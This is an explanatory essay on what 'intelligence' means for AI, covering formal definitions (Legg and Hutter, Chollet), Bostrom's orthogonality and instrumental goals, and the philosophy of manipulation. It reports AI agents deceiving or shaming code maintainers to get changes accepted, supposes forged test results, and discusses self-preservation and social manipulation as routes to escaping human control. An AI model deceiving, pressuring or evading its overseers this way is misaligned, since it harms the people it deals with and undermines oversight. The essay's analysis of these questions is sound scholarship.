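# What "smart" means for AI systems: whether intelligence, manipulation and goal pursuit can be separated

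## The terms and the three questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking. Its researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Some define it as the ability to get results, and others as quick learning, sound judgement or a certain range of abilities. The definition affects whether skill at manipulating people counts as part of intelligence, and whether a machine could be very intelligent without pursuing goals or understanding minds.

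One example shows most of the difficulty. In a shared software project, anyone may propose a change to the code, but a reviewer must approve it. A company tells an AI system to get a change accepted, and the reviewer worries that it might slow the program down. The system can improve the change until that worry no longer applies, or argue for it honestly with real measurements. It can also deceive or pressure the reviewer by inventing test results, opening fake accounts to beg for the change, or publishing a post that shames the reviewer for holding everyone up. If deceiving or pressuring the reviewer is the quickest way to get the change accepted, is it also the smart way?

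The false accounts and the shaming post both resemble real events. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in which an AI system used false identities to press a real project's maintainer to approve malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive, though AISI had given it open internet access and switched off the developer's misuse filters. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), copied in the AI Incident Database, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, says he rejected an AI system's code and then found that it had published an attack on him. He also claims that the system did this without human direction.

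Two people can agree on every fact of such a case and still disagree about whether the system was smart. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces such disagreements to the word itself. It classes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one used both to describe a thing and to judge its value, as "health" is. If this is right, measurement alone cannot settle the definition, because someone must first decide which behaviour deserves to be called intelligent. Much of what depends on the definition can still be tested.

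### Agents, capabilities and dispositions

An agent is a system whose choice of actions depends on their results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A script that resubmits the same change every Monday fails this test, because it would carry on even if resubmitting made the reviewer refuse.

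Goal pursuit means choosing actions because they make some outcome more likely, and adjusting when obstacles appear. A system that responds to the reviewer's objection by writing a faster version is pursuing a goal in this sense. This definition doesn't require consciousness, and the goal can come from outside the system, as it does here from the company. Goal pursuit can also be brief. A system might spend an afternoon trying to get one change approved and carry no aim over to the next job.

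Capability is what a system can do when it tries, or when someone makes it try. Disposition, which some researchers call propensity, is what it tends to do when left to choose. Two systems might both argue honestly with the reviewer, even though one can't construct a convincing false account and the other can but chooses not to. Their records on this project would look identical, but the company should have different reasons for trusting each. The incapable system will stay harmless in this respect under any instruction, at least until someone improves it. The other is safe only as long as its disposition holds, and a harder task or a different prompt might change that disposition.

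To tell the two systems apart, an evaluator could order each one, in a closed test, to deceive a stand-in reviewer. If one fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have refused or done badly on purpose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully demonstrating it. Success shows that the competence exists, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

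Dispositions can also be measured. The usual statistical model of ability gives each task a difficulty *b* and each system an ability θ, and the chance of success rises steadily with θ − *b*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends this model to propensities, for which more is not always better. A system will fail if it is too timid to answer the reviewer or so pushy that the reviewer stops reading. The extended model therefore gives each task an interval from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ, and success is most likely when the system's propensity falls inside it. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity predicted differences in performance.

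The experiments covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Manipulation comes up only as an illustration, in the claim that a system that communicates well but seldom manipulates should succeed less often at persuasion tasks. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a later paper from the same line of work, provides material for testing more propensities and uses prompts to move a system up and down a scale from −3 to +3. Since a prompt can do this, there is reason not to treat a disposition as a fixed trait.

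### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or not. Deception is causing someone to believe something false in order to achieve some end. It doesn't require a false statement. For example, a system whose change has nothing to do with security could give the reviewer an accurate list of disasters caused by delayed security fixes, and leave the reviewer believing that delaying this change is dangerous.

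Manipulation is harder to define. A working definition is influencing someone by trickery, pressure or other means that bypass their reasoning. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026), groups most accounts into three families and finds problems with each.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little besides subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine). It excludes guilt trips, for example, because the target is still thinking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a popular refinement that equates manipulation with hidden influence. But nagging and peer pressure are obvious, and most people call them manipulative. A definition that covers every non-rational influence is too broad, because it includes graphic warnings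 about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview.

The trickery account extends the idea of deception. A manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, unwarranted guilt or misplaced attention, as Iago does to Othello. Invented test results and false accounts fit this description well. Nagging again does not, since a nagged parent may have no mistaken beliefs. Supporters also disagree about whether a mental state must be faulty by the influencer's standard or by an objective one. This matters for machines because the influencer's standard applies only if the influencer has opinions.

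On the pressure account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that no reasonable person would resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. Most writers who hold this account treat such pressure as one kind of manipulation among others.

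In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but that leaves open what the two have in common. Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake, trickery by producing a faulty mental state and pressure by getting people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions and instead identifies it by its resemblance to clear cases.

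Writers on AI have tended to define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits the false accounts but not the shaming post, whose aim and method are both in plain view. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) would classify influence as coercion if the person notices it and does not assent to it. That also seems a poor fit, because under the definition of coercion the paper cites, the target has only one acceptable choice left, and a reviewer can still say no after a hostile blog post. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a sensible middle position, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires. The broader definition of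 manipulation, as trickery or pressure, works better for the reviewer's case.

None of these accounts makes manipulation wrong by definition, and most philosophers prefer it that way. For example, an interrogator who tricks a bomber into revealing where the bomb is has manipulated the bomber, perhaps rightly. Leaving the moral verdict out of the definition also lets us ask whether manipulation requires intelligence without assuming that it is wrong.

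### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes. One is *incentive*, which is present when a system's actions can raise its training reward by changing people's beliefs or behaviour. For example, a system has this incentive if developers reward it each time a reviewer approves its change. The system could win approval through honest argument or forgery, so an incentive to influence is not necessarily an incentive to deceive, and the system may never act on it. A system can also manipulate people without this incentive, by imitating manipulative passages in the human writing it learned from.

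*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Judging *harm* requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the right comparison is often unclear. People change their minds with or without a machine's influence, frequently for the better. Manipulation also doesn't always leave its target worse off. The proposed change might be good for the project even though the reviewer approved it because of a forgery.

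The last of the four terms, *intent*, is the most awkward to apply to a machine. In ordinary speech, to intend something is to have a mind that wants it. Even among people, it is questionable whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford entry discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, whose lavish presents make neglectful relatives feel guilty although she has no conscious plan to do so. Intent is even harder to establish for a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. To find out what effect the model predicted its message would have, an observer would need its world model, the information inside it from which the results of actions can be predicted. That information is implicit in the network, and researchers cannot easily extract it.

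Intent can be defined functionally, without settling what, if anything, the machine wants. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. One version they discuss, by co-author Henry Ashton, was inspired by criminal law. In his most basic definition, a system intended a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and stood to gain from it by the system's own measure.

 

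In the reviewer's case, the system could have argued honestly. It can also detect whether it gets approval, and it counts approval as success. Foresight is the condition outsiders struggle to check.

Experiments can partly stand in for it. Testers could swap in a reviewer who ignores popularity. If the system drops the false accounts and forges test results instead, it is adapting to what influences the reviewer, much as the definition from Kenton and colleagues would require. If it keeps making accounts, it may only be repeating a pattern from its training. Researchers still haven't agreed how much such adaptation counts as intent. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may use concepts so different from people's that its planning doesn't look like an attempt to change someone's mind, even when it has that effect.

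The Stanford entry lists other ways to handle intent. One can drop it from the definition of manipulation, keep it and deny that machines manipulate, or adopt Michael Klenk's view that a manipulator disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target. The functional account has the advantage that people who disagree about machine minds can run the same test. It still leaves blame with the designers.

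### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. Premack and Woodruff, in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them yield predictions.

The standard test is the false belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves it to a box. The child being tested must say where Sally will look when she comes back. As Leslie (2000) explains, a correct prediction has to consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Her belief is false, so a child who answers based on where the marble really is gets it wrong.

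Passing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system can get the right answer without attributing beliefs to anyone. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough. A system could likewise learn that reviewers approve changes that arrive with tests, without representing what a reviewer fears. A more demanding ability, which researchers call planning theory of mind, is using an understanding of someone's mind to plan how to change it.

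### What might come apart

Three questions recur in disputes about smart machines. Is manipulation part of intelligence? Does intelligence lead to goal pursuit? Does effective goal pursuit require an understanding of minds?

Each question depends on what "separate" means. Height and weight are separate by definition, and a tall person can be light, but taller people tend to weigh more. Engineering skill and skill at deceiving reviewers may likewise be different by definition, and some possible system might have the first without the second. Systems as companies now build them might still acquire both, because they learn from human writing that contains both. An argument about meanings can establish that the two skills differ by definition, and one working example would establish that a system with only the first is possible. Only measurements of actual systems can show whether they tend to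 acquire both.

Four positions give different verdicts on the reviewer's case:

- Intelligence is the power to bring about outcomes, so deceiving the reviewer is smart if it works and nothing later undoes the gain.
- Intelligence is learning and prediction, with goals supplied from outside, so what counts is how quickly the system worked out the code and the reviewer, whatever it then did with the knowledge.
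- Intelligence includes good judgement about goals, so a system that deceives a colleague to win approval for a minor change has shown a defect in its intelligence.
- Intelligence is a set of separate abilities, social skill among them, so the system may be strong at handling people and weak at programming, and no single score for "smart" captures both.

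## Intelligence as the power to bring about outcomes

Experts often connect intelligence with getting results. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They seem at first to have little in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, equated intelligence with judgement or good sense. The psychologist Edwin Boring said it was whatever intelligence tests measure. Robert Sternberg called it skill in achieving whatever you want in life, such as good grades or a career in basketball.

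Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, relates to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because Legg and Hutter regard them as means to achieving goals. An agent without them would fail in many environments, so the definition already covers them.

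They admit that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct. The survey is also weaker evidence about machines than about people, because about half of its definitions came from psychologists, who were describing creatures that already had goals.

### The formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter state their definition mathematically. The agent, π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that uses the same history to give probabilities for what the agent observes next and for its reward, a number from 0 to 1. The reward sets the goal, so whoever designs the environment can teach an agent what to do without explaining it in words, as a trainer teaches a dog with treats.

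An agent's value in one environment, *V*, is its expected total reward over the interaction. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ, is then:

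Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that keep the total reward within the limit.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, so it has to guess from what it has seen, and the weights ensure that agents that prefer simpler guesses do better on average. IQ tests also reward simpler guesses. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

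Nobody can calculate Υ exactly for a real system, because no program can compute *K* in general. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning Υ into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The formula is still useful for seeing what a results-based definition implies.

### An honest agent and a manipulative one

In an invented example with two environments, one is a puzzle with *K* = 3 and the other is a negotiation with *K* = 5, in which lying to the other party gets better terms. Two agents are equally good at the puzzle, but only one of them lies in the negotiation.

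| Environment | *K* | Weight | Honest agent's *V* | Manipulative agent's *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Negotiation | 5 | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.125 | 0.1375 |

The puzzle adds 0.9 ÷ 8 = 0.1125 to each agent's total. The negotiation adds 0.0125 for the honest agent and 0.025 for the manipulative one. If the two agents do equally well everywhere else, the formula ranks the manipulative agent as more intelligent.

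The formula favours manipulation in some environments but not all. The full set *E* also contains negotiations in which the other party checks every claim and walks away from liars. *V* covers the whole interaction, so a lie that wins the first round but ruins the next ten lowers it. Agents that can tell which kind of negotiation they are in score highest. But an agent that never lies gives up reward in every environment where lying would have increased it.

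The formula also doesn't distinguish between an honest agent that scores only 0.4 because it can't lie and one that scores 0.4 because it is disposed not to, since it measures only what the agent does. Legg and Hutter aren't troubled by abilities that an agent has no desire to use, saying that such intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". That seems too hasty. The company with the code reviewer has a practical reason to care whether its system can't deceive or merely doesn't, since a new instruction might change the system's disposition but not its ability.

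### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that machines more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. They also define intelligence by what it does, but without the weighted sum. On the book's website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The stock market predicts within a narrow domain. The chess program Stockfish steers within one, because it reaches checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

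Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is grey. If you pay forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave the right answer, they earn more by overstating their confidence. Reporting 80% and 20% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8. (The website gives the first figure as 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Paying by the logarithm of the probability fixes this, because a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. The average score becomes 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the reported probability of blue, which is highest when *p* is exactly 0.8.

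Other scoring rules also reward honest reports, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithm gives the same total score however you divide up the question. For example, asking about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together gives the same total as asking about one and then the other, because the probabilities multiply and so their logarithms add.

Because there is only one reality to predict, two systems that start with the same information will tend to agree more as they improve. In the reviewer's case, two excellent predictors would give similar odds that forged test results would win approval.

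They might still do different things with that prediction, because steering has what Yudkowsky and Soares call a free parameter, the destination. Two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. More data and computing power will tend to correct a system's false predictions, but nothing comparable moves its destination toward the one its designers wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw mathematical support from the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which is about choices between gambles. If an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, it chooses as if it had assigned a number (a utility) to each outcome and were maximising the average. The theorem doesn't limit which outcomes get high utilities. It takes the probabilities as given, and other theorems deal with beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares take the rough lesson of these theorems to be that anything pursuing some outcomes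 over others is either wasteful or well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate waste with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they were sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refuses, the fox has wasted either energy by jumping or grapes by refusing. It has let a failure of steering, not reaching the grapes, corrupt its prediction of how they taste. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient, and that real systems don't have separate modules for prediction and steering. Prediction takes some steering, for instance when it requires an experiment.

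How intelligent an honest negotiator is judged to be depends on which goal is used to assess it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that you can't judge how competently people order pizza until you know which toppings they like. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants to reach a deal honestly, and gets the best one available on those terms, has pursued its goal well. Legg and Hutter's formula would give that agent a lower score for the reward it gave up by being honest, because in their framework the environment sets the goal. These two results-based definitions can therefore disagree about an agent that chooses not to lie, though both would count an agent that *can't* lie as lacking a useful skill.

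Yudkowsky and Soares count that skill as part of intelligence because they reject "book smarts" as the meaning of the word. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, also on the book's website, lists social manipulation alongside scientific discovery and strategic planning as tasks at which machines might surpass people. Yudkowsky made the case earlier in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He complains that the word makes people imagine a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, and that when they say professional success takes more than intelligence, they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain".

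He is right that charisma comes from the brain, but so does control of breathing, so this doesn't establish that charisma is intelligence. He also has to assume that any mental skill that helps people get what they want counts as intelligence, which is the definition in dispute. The essay does show that a narrower definition can mislead. Someone who thinks of intelligence as book learning may assume that a more intelligent machine would be no better at handling people.

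### Final goals and instrumental goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

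Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible and doesn't predict which ones companies will build. Bostrom says that giving a machine a goal of your choosing could be difficult even if you knew how to make it intelligent. The thesis concerns how intelligence and goals can be combined, so it also leaves open whether a system could be highly intelligent with no goal at all.

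Some people reply that a really intelligent agent would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still plan flawlessly for what he does care about, and that this is enough to make him intelligent in the sense the thesis needs. The answer works, but partly because of how Bostrom defines intelligence. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes judging one's goals will say his definition leaves out the ability that might lead an agent to reject counting sand.

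Bostrom's second thesis is that many intelligent agents with different final goals are likely to share a few instrumental goals, which they pursue because these help them achieve their final goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running and acquires more computers.

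Manipulation isn't on this list, but it appears in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, includes social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage people to act as it wants.

Manipulation follows readily from the 2012 list, because people own the computers, approve the changes and can switch machines off. An agent that needs computers, approval or to keep running has a reason to influence those people, and deception is one way to do so. A system whose goal is faster code and one whose goal is more digits of pi could both benefit from the reviewer's approval. The ability to manipulate would therefore be useful for most final goals, much as money would be.

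It doesn't follow that most goals would give an agent *enough* reason to manipulate. An honest argument may take less effort, and a liar who gets caught may lose partners for good. Bostrom himself says an agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal because others will refuse deals with an agent they can't trust. This works only if they can verify the change. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* applies similar reasoning to voters, who may prefer a principled leader to a schemer because they can more easily verify that the principled leader will serve their interests. An agent that values honesty for its own sake also has a reason not to deceive people, even when it would never be caught.

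### Intelligence and power

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then the most powerful people would seem to be the most intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you than on brilliant scheming. Physicists don't run the world despite their intelligence, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

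Legg and Hutter's formula addresses this by testing every agent in the same environments from the same starting point. An army or an inheritance counts as part of the environment, so the agent gets no credit for it. To compare Stalin with Trevithick, you would have to start each man in Stalin's position, then in Trevithick's, and then in a great many others, because becoming powerful in one life is only a single result.

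Luck doesn't raise an agent's score either, because *V* is the reward the agent can *expect*. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them to you one at a time. Each time you say yes, you get the money. By the thirteenth note, yes is the sensible answer, but this time he pulls out a gun and shoots you. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent choice. Patel's objection therefore works best against the short version of the definition that people use in conversation, which is the version he had given when someone first raised the problem with him.

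Yudkowsky's essay replies to a related complaint, that intelligence is no match for a gun. He points out that people had to invent guns, and money too. This is good evidence that intelligence gives our species power, but it doesn't show that the cleverest individual gets the most power. One participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book doubts even the claim about the species, suggesting that humans may owe their success to specific improvements in storing and communicating information rather than to general intelligence.

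Machines might not need to divide the work as people do. A reply to Patel suggests that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and that thousands of copies could cooperate toward the same goals. Whether these copies together would be an intelligent agent or a powerful organisation depends on what counts as one agent.

That choice matters for Legg and Hutter's definition because it ignores how much computation a system uses. They say a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. So if a system includes a warehouse full of computers, everything they enable it to do counts towards its intelligence. If the system only rents the warehouse, the computers may belong to its environment. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate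 prediction*, complain that Legg and Hutter's informal definition leaves the body and the environment largely implicit. The formula does need a boundary between the two, and anyone who draws it widely enough will count resources as intelligence.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

The manipulator's lead in the worked example depends on the weights. An honest agent with a perfect score of 1.0 on the puzzle would tie with it at 0.1375, because a gain of 0.1 on the puzzle adds as much to the total score as a gain of 0.4 on the negotiation. If a different reference machine made the negotiation the simpler environment, with *K* = 3 for the negotiation and *K* = 5 for the puzzle, this honest agent would score 0.081 and the manipulator 0.128.

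Realistic values of *K* would change the result much more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and a program describing a human reviewer would surely need more. At *K* = 100, the manipulator's advantage of 0.4 would add about 3 × 10⁻³¹ to its total. Legg and Hutter use the same arithmetic to explain why Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, has very low universal intelligence. Under the formula, skill at manipulating people is part of intelligence, but it adds almost nothing to the score unless it comes with general skills that also earn reward in simple environments.

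Critics disagree about what should replace these weights. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that simplicity is a poor substitute for a measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter had partly anticipated this objection, describing a very complex environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They still weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the world, not to solutions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

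Another proposal would make social skill matter far more. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) discusses the Darwin–Wallace distribution, which builds environments over generations and fills them with other agents of similar intelligence. Adding agents isn't enough by itself, since an environment is hardly social if its other occupants are unresponsive. Under this distribution, an agent that was bad at dealing with others could not score well. The paper acknowledges that the distribution has many problems of its own.

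The most damaging result comes from one of the formula's inventors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can overturn the ranking completely. For any policy that a computer could follow, they show how to choose the weights so that one environment dominates the sum. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The chosen policy then scores close to the maximum, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights, can score close to the minimum. The chosen policy could be "never deceive anyone" or "deceive whenever possible", provided that someone could write it as a program.

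Prediction doesn't have this problem. Changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes for an ideal predictor, because it keeps observing what actually happens. But an agent that expects permanent ruin from trying something new may never try it, and so may never find out that it was wrong.

We also can't avoid choosing weights by looking for an agent that does at least as well as its rival in every environment and better in at least one. The manipulator meets this standard in the example, but only because the example has two environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy beats another by this standard across all computable environments.

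Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could affect how agents rank. They expected that switching between *simple* machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and the machines that cause the worst problems are contrived. But nobody had found a satisfactory way to single out the natural machines, and Leike and Hutter still had no answer in 2015. They concluded that AIXI might serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of machine.

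Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the formula. They treat "intelligence" as a label for something real but still poorly understood, as fire was before chemistry. Humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and no sensible choice of weights would rank chimpanzees above humans. This is a fair reply when the gap is large, but the honest and manipulative agents differ in only one kind of task, so saying which is more intelligent still requires deciding how much that task should count.

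## Intelligence as learning and prediction, with goals supplied from outside

We often call people intelligent because they learn quickly or understand a subject well, regardless of what they do with that knowledge. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to learn, explain and predict, and having goals is separate. A weather model can forecast a storm without wanting rain. Likewise, a system that learns that a code reviewer is worried about a program getting slower could use this to write faster code, argue honestly or forge a test result, and the knowledge itself doesn't favour any of these uses.

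Under this view, unlike under Legg and Hutter's formula, honesty doesn't make an agent count as less intelligent, because an agent can know exactly which lie would work and not tell it. The view also fits how engineers improve machines, since they can make a predictor more accurate without first deciding what goals it should have.

### Chollet's measure

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and calls only the second "intelligence". Chollet thought that AI researchers were paying too much attention to skill. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because they had to learn the game. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can give it the skill by building in knowledge of chess or training it on large amounts of data.

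One way to give a program skill is to build in knowledge. An engineer might write a chatbot by listing every question and its answer. The intelligence is then the engineer's, and Chollet says the program has no more of it than the ink and paper of a written proof. The other way is to supply unlimited training data. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores millions of situations with a good action for each, and responds to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would adapt to a new game no better than it did at the start. In 2019 he thought deep-learning systems resembled this table, though he allowed that later ones might generalise better.

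His own definition measures how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. To make this exact, he uses the same idea of complexity as Legg and Hutter, the length of the shortest program that does a job. Call the shortest program that performs a task well enough the solution. Three quantities then describe a learner:

- Priors, *P*, are the share of the information in the solution that the system has before training.
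- Experience, *E*, is the relevant information that training supplies, as a proportion of the same total. It counts only what is still new to the system at each step, so a slow learner that has to see a fact three times accumulates three times as much experience from it.
- Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share of the solution you would still lack if you had both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's wording calls this the share "explained" by those two things, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

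For a system that always reaches the required skill, each task contributes:

value × skill × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)

A system that succeeds only some of the time gets proportionally less credit. Its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, and the evaluator decides how much each task is worth.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Legg and Hutter reward agents for preferring simple explanations, but Chollet argues that the simplest rule for past data may discard information needed for future cases.

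Two hypothetical systems, a memoriser and an investigator, both learn to get a change past an unfamiliar reviewer. The memoriser starts with a huge table, compiled by its developers, of which tricks work on which types of reviewer. The investigator starts with little beyond ordinary language and learns the reviewer's worries from their replies. Both always succeed, and value times skill is 1 for each.

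| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Investigator | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The investigator scores eight times as much for the same result. Priors and experience add up to 1 in both rows, because each system ends with all the information it needs, so the gap comes entirely from how much each had to generalise. If the memoriser had instead learned its tricks from millions of past negotiations, its training would cover nearly every case in the test, and *GD* would fall towards zero. A slower investigator that had to see every fact three times would have an *E* of 2.4 and contribute 0.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.15.

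Chollet's measure therefore gives little credit for manipulative tricks that are memorised, and it would give just as little for memorised honest arguments. If the investigator discovers the reviewer's worry and forges a report to relieve it, it scores the same as if it had written faster code, unless the evaluator decides, as the measure allows, that deceiving reviewers is a skill of no value. The measure also does not cover what the system wants. Chollet assumes that the system tries to produce programs that score well, and states that he does not model why it should.

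Chollet applied the definition in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the test-taker has to find the rule and draw a missing grid. Every puzzle is different, and 200 are kept private so that developers can't prepare their systems for them. Chollet based ARC on knowledge that psychologists think people are born with, about objects, simple numbers, geometry and agents that have goals. A system might therefore need to recognise that one shape is chasing another, without needing any goals of its own.

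### Learning, competence and services

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and there is a good case that it leaves something out. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that we call a child intelligent because she learns easily and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. He imagines a drug that stops a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories. She would no longer learn from one day to the next, but we would still call her solutions intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, also questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence is just efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

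Learning and competence come together in people, but engineers routinely separate them in AI systems. A company can release a fixed version of a system that performs well. Rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, but the trained system works without them. Developers can also pool the experience of thousands of copies and pass on a skill by copying a file.

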